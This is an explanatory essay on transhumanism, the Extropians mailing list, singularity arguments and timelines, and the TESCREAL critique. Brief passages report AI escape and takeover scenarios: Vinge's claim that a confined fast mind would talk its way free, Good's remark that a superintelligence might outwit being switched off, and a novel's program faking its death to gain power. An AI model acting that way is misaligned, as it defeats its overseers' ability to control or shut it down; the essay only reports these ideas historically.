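# The transhumanist movement, AI futurism and singularity timelines

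## Transhumanism, the singularity and how influence can be shown

Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to exceed the present limits of their lifespan, intelligence and bodies. The word also refers to the small movement that promotes this view, whose members organised between the late 1980s and the early 2000s through a magazine, some mailing lists and a few associations. Many people who later shaped the debate on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) met through the movement, and people still disagree about how much those meetings mattered.

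The Extropians were the first to organise. They were mostly Californian libertarians who gathered around *Extropy* magazine (1988), the Extropy Institute (1992) and its mailing list. In 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association (WTA), a membership body later renamed Humanity+. Its politics were closer to liberal democracy than the Extropians'. Its supporters included technoprogressives, left-wing transhumanists who want democratic governments to regulate enhancement technology and share it widely.

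### The word and the philosophy

The biologist Julian Huxley published his essay *Transhumanism* in 1957 (the journal *Ethics in Progress* reprinted it in 2015). He wrote that humanity had in effect become "managing director of the biggest business of all", meaning evolution, and could not refuse the job. The essay hardly mentions machines. Huxley wanted better education, towns that were not ugly, a policy against population growth and "techniques of spiritual development", and he asked why people could not learn mystical ecstasy much as they learn tennis. He believed the whole species could transcend itself in this way, and he suggested the name "transhumanism" for this belief, which he described as "man remaining man, but transcending himself".

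In an encyclopedia entry also titled *Transhumanism*, the anthropologist Abou Farman (2022) notes that Huxley speculated about space travel and reproductive technology elsewhere but not in this essay. Farman also stresses Huxley's eugenics, and the essay's call for "quality of people, not mere quantity" fits that reading.

By its own account, the modern movement did not take its name from Huxley. Max More, the British-born philosopher who co-founded *Extropy*, recalled in a mailing-list post, *Re: Defining Transhumanism*, that he had derived the word from "transhuman". The futurist F. M. Esfandiary, later FM-2030, had used that term since 1972 for people in transition to something beyond the human. Huxley's usage came to light only years later, according to More's essay *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*. More's 1990 definition differs from Huxley's, in which man remains man. It covers philosophies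 of life that seek to carry the evolution of intelligent life "beyond its currently human form and human limitations" through science and technology. More also distinguishes the two groups by their methods. Humanists tend to rely on education and culture to improve people, while transhumanists also want to change human biology, so by that test most of Huxley's programme is humanism.

More uses "posthuman" for a being that no longer faces disease, ageing or inevitable death, and that has much greater mental powers than humans and a body of its own choosing. Transhumanists' most common aims are long life, higher intelligence and mind uploading. Work on long life runs from medical research on ageing to cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later. Higher intelligence might come from genetic engineering or from links between brains and computers.

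Mind uploading means moving a mind from a brain to a computer, and the idea depends on a theory of what a mind is. Most transhumanists rely on functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by what it does: how it responds to the senses, affects other mental states and produces behaviour. On this view, silicon that does the same job as neurons has the same mental state. Max More imagines synthetic parts gradually replacing someone's neurons and working just as well, and thinks the same personality might persist throughout. Some critics call this dualism, a belief in a mind separate from matter. More answers that a functionalist mind must always run on something physical. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block raise a harder objection, that a working emulation of a brain might still have no mind.

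### The argument for an intelligence explosion

None of these aims requires a singularity, a predicted point at which machines more intelligent than humans improve themselves and change becomes too fast to foresee. That idea has a separate origin, in talks that the statistician I. J. Good gave in 1962 and 1963. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued roughly as follows:

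1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

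Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. Retellings often omit the proviso in the last step. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) and the philosopher David Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010) both end their quotation of Good just before it.

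Chalmers restated the argument as explicit premises, so that a critic can see which claims to deny. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that if there is AI, there will soon be AI+, and that if there is AI+, there will soon be AI++. He concludes that there will be AI++. Each premise is qualified by the phrase "absent defeaters", which covers disasters, lack of will and deliberate prevention. Chalmers also assumes that people can measure intelligence and compare it across systems, and he grants that a critic might reject this.

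The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on Good's reasoning, which supports it less firmly than it seems to. Even if each machine can design a better one, the improvements may shrink too quickly to produce an explosion. If the first redesign adds 10 points on some scale, the next 5, the next 2.5 and so on, improvement never stops, but the total gain never exceeds 20.

Another argument, which Chalmers traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, concerns speed alone. Suppose that computers double in speed for every two years of design work, and that machines take over the designing once they reach human level. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Physical limits would prevent infinite speed, but Chalmers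 doubts that human brains are anywhere near those limits. A speed explosion and an intelligence explosion don't depend on each other, so machines could, for example, get much faster without getting any cleverer.

The term "singularity" came from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, who used it in a 1983 article and brought it to a wider public ten years later. The mathematician John von Neumann had already talked of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history, but Vinge thinks he meant ordinary technical progress. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and Vinge added that he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four routes: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", very close links between computers and their users,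 and biological improvement of the human intellect. The last two would enhance people, so they overlap with the transhumanist programme.

Vinge argues for a break in history by comparing humans with other animals. Other animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by simulating "what if" questions in their heads. He argues that minds running such simulations at far higher speeds would be as different from humans as humans are from other animals, and that people's models of the future would then stop working.

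Vinge was gloomier than Good. He wrote that a superhuman machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, and that human extinction was one possible result. He did not think governments could stop the development of such machines, because automation brings such economic and military advantages that a country which banned it would only let someone else get there first. He did not trust confinement either, because a mind that thought a million times faster than the people confining it would eventually offer them advice that happened to set it free. But he allowed that the singularity might never come. If single neurons do far more computing than most researchers supposed, the computers of 1993 could have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and progress in hardware might level off before closing the gap.

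### Dates, forecasts and wishes

A singularity timeline is a dated prediction of the singularity. The best known is 2045, from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who extrapolates trends in computing. An AGI forecast gives a date or a probability for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans across most intellectual work, though definitions vary, sometimes widely. It need not assume that an intelligence explosion follows. Kurzweil's 2005 book contains both kinds of prediction, with human-level AI around 2030 and the singularity fifteen years later. Chalmers gave an AGI forecast in 2010, writing that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him but that its chance of arriving before 2100 was somewhere over one-half.

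These predicted events are easy to confuse. Chalmers lists four earlier predictions in one sentence: Good's of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, Vinge's of greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's of a singularity by 2021, and Kurzweil's of human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers labels each one correctly, but anyone who copies only the years will be comparing different events.

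The wish to become posthuman is a value, not a prediction. In another list post, *Defining "transhumanism", a new suggestion*, More separated the two by offering, alongside a value-laden definition, a purely factual one on which transhumanism is the view that technology could overcome human limits within the next couple of centuries. Many people have the wish without making the prediction. Bostrom reports that transhumanists disagree about the singularity and that some expect no sudden change from AI.

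Others expect a singularity but fear it. The Singularity Institute, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, existed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, as Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues explained in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The term Singularitarian nonetheless fits its founders, because it means someone who expects a singularity and considers preparing for it or bringing it about more important than most other aims.

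### What makes a movement

The date when transhumanism became a movement depends on how "movement" is defined. The sociologist James MacFarlane spent 24 months doing fieldwork among advocates of human enhancement. In *The Techno-centred Imagination* (2018), he uses Donatella della Porta and Mario Diani's definition of a social movement as an informal network of people and groups who share a distinct identity and are in conflict with "clearly identified opponents". Under this definition, a philosophy with readers would not count as a movement, and neither would a single association.

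Resource mobilisation theory, which North American sociologists developed from the 1960s, adds a more practical test. It treats joining a movement as a rational weighing of benefits and drawbacks, and focuses on strategy and the formal organisations that supply a movement with resources. Framing theory is about how members collectively describe a problem. Robert Benford and David Snow hold that a frame must name the problem, propose a solution and give people a reason to act. MacFarlane finds all three in early Extropian writing: human limitation is the problem, technology with as little regulation as possible is the solution, and the reason to act is that radical change is supposedly close.

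Historians can date most of these elements from evidence such as incorporation papers, accounts, joint declarations and people applying the label to themselves. Opponents are harder to date. In his founding essay of 1990, More attacked religion and the state in general terms. In MacFarlane's history, a specific opponent appears in 2004, when the Extropy Institute held an online summit against a report by President George W. Bush's bioethics council. On a strict reading of the definition, the movement could therefore have begun later than its organisations.

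### Four levels of influence

Influence on policy also comes in degrees, and each degree needs its own kind of proof.

| Level | What would prove it | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Officials know of the idea | Meeting records, briefing papers or an official's own testimony | An advocate's word that officials received a letter |
| Officials cite it | A quotation or reference in an official document | A similar phrase with no source |
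| Officials adopt it as a premise | A plan whose reasoning collapses without the idea | A mention in a survey of opinions |
| Officials act as they would not have acted without it | Successive drafts, minutes that record rejected options, or testimony from those who decided | A decision that merely came later |

A NASA research centre co-sponsored the symposium for which Vinge wrote his paper, and NASA included the paper in a published volume. So somebody at a US government agency very probably knew of the singularity in 1993, which is the lowest level. The volume collects outside speakers' views, so it does not show that NASA cited the idea in support of anything, let alone planned around it.

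The highest level is hard to prove. Advocates like to claim credit and critics like to assign blame, so the most valuable testimony comes from someone who gains nothing by giving it. A minister who plans for AGI could also have heard about it from a company, or from researchers who never had any contact with transhumanists, so a historian has to trace the idea back to the movement before crediting it. An official who relies on an AGI forecast is also not necessarily relying on a singularity timeline.

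### Three claims and four accounts

Three claims about the movement need separate tests. One is that it formed around 2000, but two accounts suggest an earlier date. MacFarlane sees something like a social movement by the early-to-mid 1990s, and Natasha Vita-More, a longtime insider, writes in *Intellectual Coherence in a Complex World* (2026) that transhumanism emerged prominently in that decade.

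Another claim is that AI researchers and technology executives shaped the movement's agenda and publicity. The evidence for this has to show that they changed what the movement did, through its programmes, its money or its press coverage. An executive who only adopted transhumanist ideas is evidence that the movement influenced the executive, and Farman thinks that influence ran both ways. The last claim is that people use the movement's singularity dates to influence policy. Such lobbying can fail, so proof that it happened does not prove any effect on officials.

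Four rival accounts try to explain the link between the transhumanist movement and AI. Participants remember the movement as a forum that took advanced AI seriously when few others did. Critics see one family of ideologies behind the race to AGI and call it TESCREAL. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (the hope of spreading intelligence through the universe), Rationalism (an online community devoted to better reasoning), effective altruism (the use of evidence to do the most good) and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present choices). Some scholars of religion treat belief in the singularity as a form of millennialism, the belief in an imminent, collective and total transformation of the world. The fourth account draws on the sociology of expectations, the study of how promises about future technology attract money,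 talent and authority whether or not they come true.

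## The participants' account of a forum that took advanced AI seriously early

People who belonged to the transhumanist forums of the 1990s tend to say that they discussed machine intelligence, digital money and human extinction when universities and governments mostly ignored all three, and that others later took up the ideas because many turned out to be right. Max More made this case in a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter. He recalled that from the early 1990s, members of the Extropy Institute's mailing list were discussing many ideas that now seem prophetic. He added that two graduate students with no money had started the institute, before Silicon Valley "gave millions to organizations that grew out of our movement". On this account, the ideas spread on their merits, since a group that poor could hardly have bought attention for them.

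### Descent from the Enlightenment

The participants also claim a long ancestry, which Bostrom sets out in the 2005 history. He opens with older hopes, such as the search for immortality in the *Epic of Gilgamesh*, but starts the intellectual line with the Renaissance scholar Pico della Mirandola, who declared in 1486 that man has no ready-made form and must shape himself. Francis Bacon wanted to master nature through science to improve human life, and Condorcet hoped that medicine might lengthen life without any fixed limit. La Mettrie, who described man as a collection of springs, matters most to the argument, because if people consist of matter that obeys ordinary physical laws, technology should in principle be able to change human nature as it changes everything else. Darwin then made it plausible that the present human form is an early phase of evolution. Bostrom calls the core of this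 tradition rational humanism, which relies on science and critical reason instead of revelation, and says that transhumanism has roots in it.

Bostrom distinguishes the posthuman from Nietzsche's similar-sounding "overman" because Nietzsche wanted personal growth in exceptional individuals, not new technology. He thinks transhumanism, with its concern for individual liberty and the welfare of all sentient beings, has at least as much in common with John Stuart Mill as with Nietzsche. He describes state eugenics as a crime that discredited centrally imposed visions of a better world, though critics give a different account of how transhumanism relates to eugenics.

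The older figures are linked to transhumanism mostly by resemblance. Condorcet and the Extropians hoped for similar things, but that doesn't show that the Extropians got their hopes from Condorcet. The links are firmer from 1923, when the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane published *Daedalus*, a bestseller about genetic control and artificial wombs that set off a chain of similar essays. In the Extropians' heyday, a journalist for The Observer (1995) gave them a different ancestry of Ayn Rand, Friedrich Hayek, Nietzsche, comic books and science fiction, and described the members' special handshake. Bostrom had a reason to prefer the more distinguished ancestry, since by his own account he and Pearce founded the WTA partly to make transhumanism academically respectable and rid it of the "cultishness" that some critics saw.

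### The Extropians mailing list

The participants' main evidence is the Extropians list, an email discussion list that began in 1991. At first only paying members could join, and they were not allowed to copy posts to outsiders. In a 1999 post, *Re: Nextropians*, Yudkowsky quoted a member who said that nobody had archived the early years. With real or feigned horror, Yudkowsky compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria.

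Most of what outsiders can read therefore dates from 1996 or later. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* puts the archive at 130,000 messages from about 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or about 45 messages a day. With the successor list, the total is 256,000 messages over 20 years. Besides Bostrom and Yudkowsky, the regular or well-known members included the economist Robin Hanson, the game developer and cryptographer Hal Finney, and Nick Szabo and Wei Dai, who each designed a form of digital money.

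*The Future Is Extropian* (2025), an essay by a former list administrator who writes as Axios, attributes the list's success to a culture in which members criticised one another bluntly but in good faith and gained standing by writing clearly, whatever their credentials. Bostrom is less enthusiastic, saying that the quality of posts varied, "putting it mildly", but that the best discussions of future technologies were in some respects far ahead of anything in print.

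Maxwell Tabarrok, a later reader of the archive, writes in *A Double Feature on The Extropians* (2023) that he was "constantly surprised" by how much of the modern discussion of AI and existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or its long-term potential) members had already covered in 1996. His account is stronger evidence than a founder's memory because the posts are dated. But he was writing for effective altruists, whom he says the Extropians influenced, so he was looking for the origins of a discussion his readers already cared about.

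### The 1998 exchange on Vinge's singularity

Hanson thought discussions of the singularity made no progress because everyone meant something different by the term. In September 1998 he asked the list's members to criticise one specific version, Vinge's, and forwarded Vinge's replies. He later published a selection of 15 posts.

Finney (1998) questioned a popular analogy, that a posthuman would be to a human as a human is to an insect, which suggests that people can know nothing about posthumans. Finney argued that insects have crude models of people that work. A butterfly behaves as if people were large animals to avoid, which is useful because some people do try to catch butterflies. Lice and cockroaches have prospered alongside humans with equally crude models. People might likewise predict a few simple things about posthumans, perhaps from the principles of evolution, without understanding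 their thoughts.

Hanson objected on grounds of economic history. He read Vinge as claiming that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved, and he saw two problems:

1. Progress sped up greatly over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, although human brains ran no faster.
2. Computers became vastly faster during the twentieth century, and progress hardly sped up at all.

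Finney replied that all the world's computers might still be too weak compared with all the world's brains to make a difference, but that this would change within decades. Hanson accepted this for the sake of argument and estimated that output might then double about every two years. That would be an enormous change, since Bostrom puts the doubling time of the modern world economy at about fifteen years, but Hanson doubted that it was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

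Hanson also criticized Yudkowsky, who had published a version of the speed explosion argument. Hanson pointed out that the human population had tripled since 1930 without a matching change in the doubling time of computer hardware, and that no one would expect twice as many computer researchers to halve that time. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the scenario as an illustration and that it was not plausible as it stood. But he also thought that, given computing power equal to a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could have an AI with transhuman scientific abilities running within five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. He never got such a project, so the forecast can't be tested, but it shows how confident some members were.

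Vinge reduced his position to two claims. Superhuman intelligence looked plausible if technical progress continued for some years, and the progress that followed would be harder to understand than any before it. He also ranked the possible outcomes, though he called it foolish to bet. A very sudden takeoff through a mass of small networked machines came first. No singularity at all, because programmers never learn to manage complex software, came second. The enhancement of human intelligence and a gentle merging of society with its machines, both slower routes, tied for third. Hanson conceded with "O.K. Uncle". As far as he could tell, Vinge meant only that big changes would come with superhuman minds, and would not defend his opinions on how soon or how fast.

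Other members were less sure that a singularity was coming. Damien Sullivan argued that companies and markets already do things that no single mind can grasp, so in one sense the singularity had already happened. Yudkowsky posted a parody in the style of the King James Bible, in which the singularity appears to each expert in terms of their own profession and the experts are all still debating at the end.

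The exchange is good evidence that members took the subject seriously. Hanson's question, whether more research effort produces proportionally faster progress, bears directly on the weak step in Good's argument. The exchange fits less well with Axios's description of a forum where people with different assumptions tested one another's ideas hard, because Hanson complained at the time that such discussions broke up into lists of possibilities and that no single view got enough criticism to make progress. The exchange also consists of only 15 posts, which a participant chose from a list that averaged more than a thousand a month.

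### Digital money

Digital money is the participants' best example of an idea from the list that was later built. According to Bitcoin Magazine, extropians thought they needed it to create a free and prosperous society. In the early 1990s Finney urged fellow members to work on it, and Szabo moved to Amsterdam to join DigiCash, the cryptographer David Chaum's company, according to *Digital Cash*. Szabo later designed bit gold, Dai designed b-money and Finney built a currency called RPOW. All three resemble Bitcoin, which someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto announced in 2008. At an Extropy Institute conference in 2001, Szabo also described smart contracts, which are agreements that execute automatically. His example, reported by CryptoCoinsNews, was a car key that stops working if the buyer misses a payment.

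More goes further and says that Finney "and several other extropians created Bitcoin". He offers no proof, and Finney, Szabo and Dai all denied being Satoshi. The Extropians were also not the first to work on digital cash, since Chaum was already doing so when Szabo left California to join him. The Bitcoin Annotated traces b-money and Hashcash, another forerunner of Bitcoin, to a different forum, the mailing list of the cypherpunks, programmers who promoted privacy through cryptography. Some people belonged to both groups, so it's hard to say which deserves the credit.

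Emails between Satoshi and Dai show that Satoshi had not heard of bit gold until Dai mentioned it. An idea can look like the source of a later invention, and come from the right circle of people, even if the inventor had never seen it.

### Old friends who disagree

On 9 January 2026 More, Yudkowsky, Vita-More and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, all veterans of the list, met online for an unmoderated discussion of AI. In *AI and Human Change*, Vita-More (2025) had invited people to hear "four longtime friends with different views", and their views turned out to be very different.

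Yudkowsky holds that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods whose workings nobody can inspect, everyone will die. He wants a treaty under which the United States and China would bomb the data centres of a country that broke it. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), a report by the transhumanist writer Giulio Prisco, notes that Yudkowsky would count this as a success if humanity survived, even if it meant a conventional war. More answered that delay also kills, because everyone alive is dying of ageing and AGI might help to stop that. He also considers the control over people that a ban would need a threat in itself. Sandberg hopes that several layers of imperfect safeguards will be enough. Vita-More favours merging with AI and giving some weight to the preferences of machines. On her project's page, *Human+ AI*, she objects that Yudkowsky's metaphors present a possibility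 as a certainty.

More also asked why many AIs with different training should all turn against people. According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an anonymous summary of the recording, Yudkowsky replied that an AI with a thousand goals, none of them friendly to you, will treat you just as badly as an AI with one. This counters the idea that complicated goals are safe in themselves, but it doesn't answer More, because it assumes that none of the goals is friendly.

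Prisco, who openly sides with the transhumanists, describes a growing tension between them and "doomers", though the division is less neat than that. Yudkowsky still has some hope for making humans more intelligent, because many people start out friendly and others can check whether they stay that way. He sketched a plan in which a hundred very cautious uploaded humans would modify one member of the group at a time and watch for changes. He told the others that they differed in their predictions, not their values.

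The disagreement helps the participants because a forum whose members now want opposite policies on AI does not look like a disciplined campaign, though it also weakens their claim to have been right. The members asked early what advanced AI would do to people, and nearly thirty years later four of the best known still disagree about the answer. Yudkowsky, who once promoted superintelligence on the list, now regards his "Friendly AI" project as a failure. He had wanted researchers to design such a mind cleanly from scratch, but they went on to train systems they cannot see into.

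### Who was first, and who learned from whom

Participants wrote most of this history, and their accounts differ on who thought of the "paperclip maximizer", an AI that destroys humanity in order to make as many paperclips as possible. An old version of *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry in the Rationalists' own wiki on LessWrong, credited Bostrom. Later versions credited conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and then Yudkowsky alone, writing on the Extropians list. Yudkowsky did mention such an AI there in March 2003, some five months before Bostrom's paper appeared online, but Bostrom must have written the paper earlier than that. At the 2026 debate, both Yudkowsky and Sandberg said they might have originated the idea.

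The participants can reply that they have published much of the evidence against themselves. Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, compiled a timeline of arguments about AI as a catastrophic risk (Muehlhauser 2012), and most of them predate the list by decades. Samuel Butler worried in 1863 that machines would replace humans as the dominant beings on Earth. Good wrote in 1959 that an "explosion" of machine intelligence might lead to utopia or to human extermination, and in 1970 that switching off a superintelligent machine might not work because it would outwit people. In a 1977 novel, a program fakes its own death to gain power in secret. Muehlhauser concludes that such ideas grew gradually as they passed from person to person, and hopes that knowing this will reduce "unwarranted hero worship". He still credits the list with many new ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others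 later developed in public.

The claim that the list was decades ahead of universities and governments is also somewhat exaggerated. The symposium where Vinge spoke, which NASA co-sponsored, took place only two years after the list began. Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, sixteen years after the exchange with Vinge. The list's contribution was continuous discussion of questions that others had raised once and dropped.

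People also tend to remember the successes. Anyone who searches 130,000 messages on a wide range of subjects will find some that look prophetic, and few people look for the failed predictions. Tabarrok is an exception, because he also went back to predictions with specific dates that members made in 1995. Prisco says in Turing Church's *A conversation with Max More* that he used to find the old timelines unrealistically optimistic, but that recent progress in AI has made him far more hopeful. That is a reasonable answer about AI, but it doesn't extend to nanotechnology, where Bostrom conceded in 2005 that most of the billions in research funding had gone to work unlike the molecular machines the transhumanists had in mind.

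Even a correct early idea may have had no influence. Axios insists on "lineage not coincidence" and argues that individual members carried ideas from one field to another. His own career is an example: he ran the list in 1996 and from 2001 to 2003 worked at an AI company alongside Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. But people who already cared about AI had good reason to join the list, and they might have done the same work without it. According to More, the novelist Charles Stross credited years of reading the list for the ideas in *Accelerando*. This account is secondhand, but it is better evidence because it identifies a specific influence.

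More's point about poverty is also limited. It can explain how the ideas spread in the 1990s, when the institute had no money, but not what happened after millions in funding arrived.

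## The critics' account of one family of ideologies behind the race to AGI

The critics agree with the participants that a small circle took superintelligent machines seriously when most AI researchers laughed at the idea. But they draw the opposite moral and blame that circle for the race to build AGI. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres made the fullest case in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a paper that the journal *First Monday* published in April 2024.

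Gebru and Torres asked which ideologies drive the race to AGI. According to Anuja Jaiswal (2025), in a summary also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they drew on leading figures' writings, investigative reporting about projects and their funding, and scholarship about eugenics and transhumanism. They make three claims, and a reader could accept any one and reject the other two. The historical claim is that seven ideologies share members, aims and an origin in eugenics. The causal claim is that these ideologies drive the attempt to build AGI. The moral claim is that the attempt harms people, and that researchers should instead build systems with a defined purpose.

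Both authors have a personal stake. Torres spent years in the longtermist movement and worked as a research assistant on one of Kurzweil's books. Gebru, who researches algorithmic bias, said at a public event with Torres, transcribed in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, that the people behind AGI were "preventing me from doing my job".

### Seven ideologies and one acronym

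Gebru and Torres coined the acronym to save words. Torres explained at the Truthdig event that their draft had become unmanageable because each influential person belonged to so many groups. The main example was Bostrom, a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, expects a singularity, has close ties to the Rationalists and effective altruists, and helped found longtermism. His Future of Humanity Institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for many years. Torres calls transhumanism the "backbone" of the bundle and thinks longtermism joins the other parts into one view of what the future should be.

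Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a sympathetic guide with references to the paper's sections, gives these dates and names, among others:

| Ideology | When it appeared | People listed |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Word in 1957, movement in the late 1980s | Huxley, More, Pearce, Bostrom |
| Extropianism | 1988 | More, Bostrom, Yudkowsky |
| Singularitarianism | Word in 1991 | Kurzweil, Yudkowsky |
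| Rationalism | 2009, with the website LessWrong | Yudkowsky, the blogger Scott Alexander, the investor Peter Thiel |
| Cosmism, in its modern form | 2010 | The AI researcher Ben Goertzel |
| Effective altruism | 2011 | The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, Bostrom |
| Longtermism | Late 2010s | MacAskill, Ord, Bostrom, Elon Musk |

Bostrom appears in four rows and Yudkowsky in three, so the claim of overlap is largely right about the leaders. Their overlap is much weaker evidence about everyone else, because a few people who belong to every group can connect groups whose other members have little in common.

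Cosmism fits the critics' account worst. Goertzel is the only person Globaia lists for it, and he is listed for no other ideology. Gebru said she had not known what cosmism was until she worked on the paper, and Oliver Habryka of LessWrong has said he has never met a cosmist. But Goertzel matters to the history of AGI. He co-edited the first book on the subject, in 2007, and wanted what he called "transhuman AGI". Gebru said she had not seen such a direct link before, and that finding it made her sad.

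Besides people, Gebru and Torres point to the money a handful of billionaires gave to several parts of the bundle, and to a shared expectation of either utopia or apocalypse. Pearce, for instance, hoped for the abolition of all suffering, while Bostrom called doom the "default outcome" of an AGI with the wrong goals. Gebru also sees an urge to maximise some quantity in all seven ideologies. Torres agreed that utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise total welfare, had been a huge influence, but added that someone can be a transhumanist, an effective altruist or even a longtermist without being a utilitarian. This evidence better supports a network of ideologies with a family resemblance than a single doctrine.

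### The line from eugenics

Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics. The first began with Francis Galton, who argued in 1869 that selective marriage could produce a highly gifted race and who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. Its followers wanted people with desirable traits to have more children and people they judged unfit to have fewer. California sterilised people by force from 1909 until 1979, and Nazi Germany used its programme as a template. The second wave relies on technologies such as genetic engineering, which might change people within one generation and leave the choice to individuals.

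Huxley links transhumanism to eugenics because he became president of the British Eugenics Society two years after his essay on transhumanism. According to Torres, eugenicists like him first wanted to perfect the human stock and later to transcend it, and modern transhumanists adopted the later goal along with the methods of second-wave eugenics.

The evidence about Huxley is good, but the evidence linking him to the transhumanists of the 1990s is weaker. If More learned of Huxley's usage only after choosing the word "transhumanism", the ideas did not reach him through the name. They could still have reached the movement another way, and Bostrom's own history of transhumanism includes Haldane's book on genetic control. The critics and the transhumanists therefore partly agree about the movement's intellectual ancestors. Descent from those ancestors is hardest to show for effective altruism,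 which began with global poverty and only later turned towards AI and the far future.

Transhumanists reply that they reject coercion. Bostrom calls state eugenics a crime, and most transhumanists want people to decide for themselves whether to use enhancement technology. Philosophers call this position "liberal eugenics", as opposed to the authoritarian kind. Torres uses the term too, but thinks a liberal programme would in practice become "very illiberal". This might happen through competition. If most parents in a city paid for more intelligent children, the rest might feel that they had to do the same or see their own children fall behind. That would be a loss of freedom, but parents already face similar pressure over schools, and it is very different from a state sterilising people against their will. Whether "eugenics" is the right word depends on whether it means using force to improve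 human heredity or just aiming to improve it, as transhumanists who favour genetic enhancement do.

Gebru and Torres also argue that the prejudices of the first wave survive. DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, says on its page about the paper that racism, xenophobia, classism, ableism and sexism are "widespread within the movement to build AGI". The paper cites 1996 messages from the Extropians mailing list in which leading figures ranked races by intelligence, while other members worried that the press would call the movement neo-Nazi. It also cites approving references to Charles Murray, a writer known for his claims about race and IQ. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described an internal scoring system that deducted points from a candidate with an IQ of 100 and awarded points only for an IQ above 120.

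These dated documents and first-hand testimony count heavily against the people concerned, but they are a poor measure of how common such views were. Torres said that once you start looking for such attitudes "they show up everywhere", which describes a search for examples with no count and no comparison group. The participants' search for prophetic messages has the same fault. A fair test would compare a random sample of posts with one from another technical forum of the same years.

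Even a proven descent would not make present-day transhumanism wrong. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this point by arguing that nearly everything Gebru and Torres say about millenarianism echoes theological and political debates of the early and middle twentieth century. If ancestry discredits ideas, it discredits the critics' ideas too. Some AI ethics researchers nonetheless use the descent to attack work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), a survey of the quarrel between the two fields, reports their view that these ideologies undermine the legitimacy of the whole alignment agenda. But an argument that AI is dangerous could be sound regardless of who first made it.

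### From the hope of utopia to systems without a purpose

The causal claim depends on an argument about motives. In Torres's undated reference entry *TESCREAL*, it goes roughly like this:

1. The movement wants to create posthumans who will spread through the accessible universe.
2. A superintelligent AGI could do the necessary engineering, and without one utopia is probably impossible.
3. So people who hold this view must build AGI as fast as they can while making sure that they can control it.

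Torres concludes that the race "emerged to fulfill the cosmic mission of realizing utopia". Gebru and Torres are more cautious in their paper. They acknowledge that many people who work on AGI don't hold these views, and claim only that the ideologies drive the race through the beliefs of the people who set its goals and fund it.

The critics think the fear of extinction also drives the race to AGI. If somebody is going to build AGI anyway, people who consider themselves careful have a reason to build it first. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness in AI safety, applies this to the AI safety movement and argues that the threat of apocalypse "animates their quest to develop it first". It also argues, following the theorist Sylvia Wynter, that the humanity this movement hopes to save leaves out Black and other marginalised people.

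The moral claim rests mainly on an engineering argument. Engineers test a product against the job it has to do, and AGI has no agreed job. OpenAI's charter defines it by economically valuable work, while Peter Voss, who says he helped to coin the term, defines it by the cognitive abilities of a well-educated human. Gebru and Torres call such systems "unscoped" and say nobody can design proper tests for them. They point to Galactica, a model Meta advertised in 2022 as able to summarise papers, solve mathematical problems and do much else. Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had prompted it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense, some of it antisemitic.

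They also list harms to workers and the public. Kenyan workers labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters, some for as little as $1.32 an hour. LAION-5B, a set of five billion images used to train image generators, contained child sexual abuse material. Gebru and Torres argue that companies that call themselves safety organisations can use talk of future catastrophe to avoid answering for present harm. They would prefer "well-scoped" systems, such as one that detects a crop disease or translates a particular language.

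None of this depends on Galton, Huxley or the mailing list, and the testing argument would be just as good if every founder of an AI company were interested only in money. Its weakness is that testers can still check a general system on each job somebody wants to give it. They can't check uses nobody has thought of, which is a serious gap but a smaller one than having no tests. Some of the listed harms have little to do with generality, since a company that builds a crop disease detector can also underpay its image labelers. A full comparison would also have to count general systems' benefits, which have grown a great deal since 2024.

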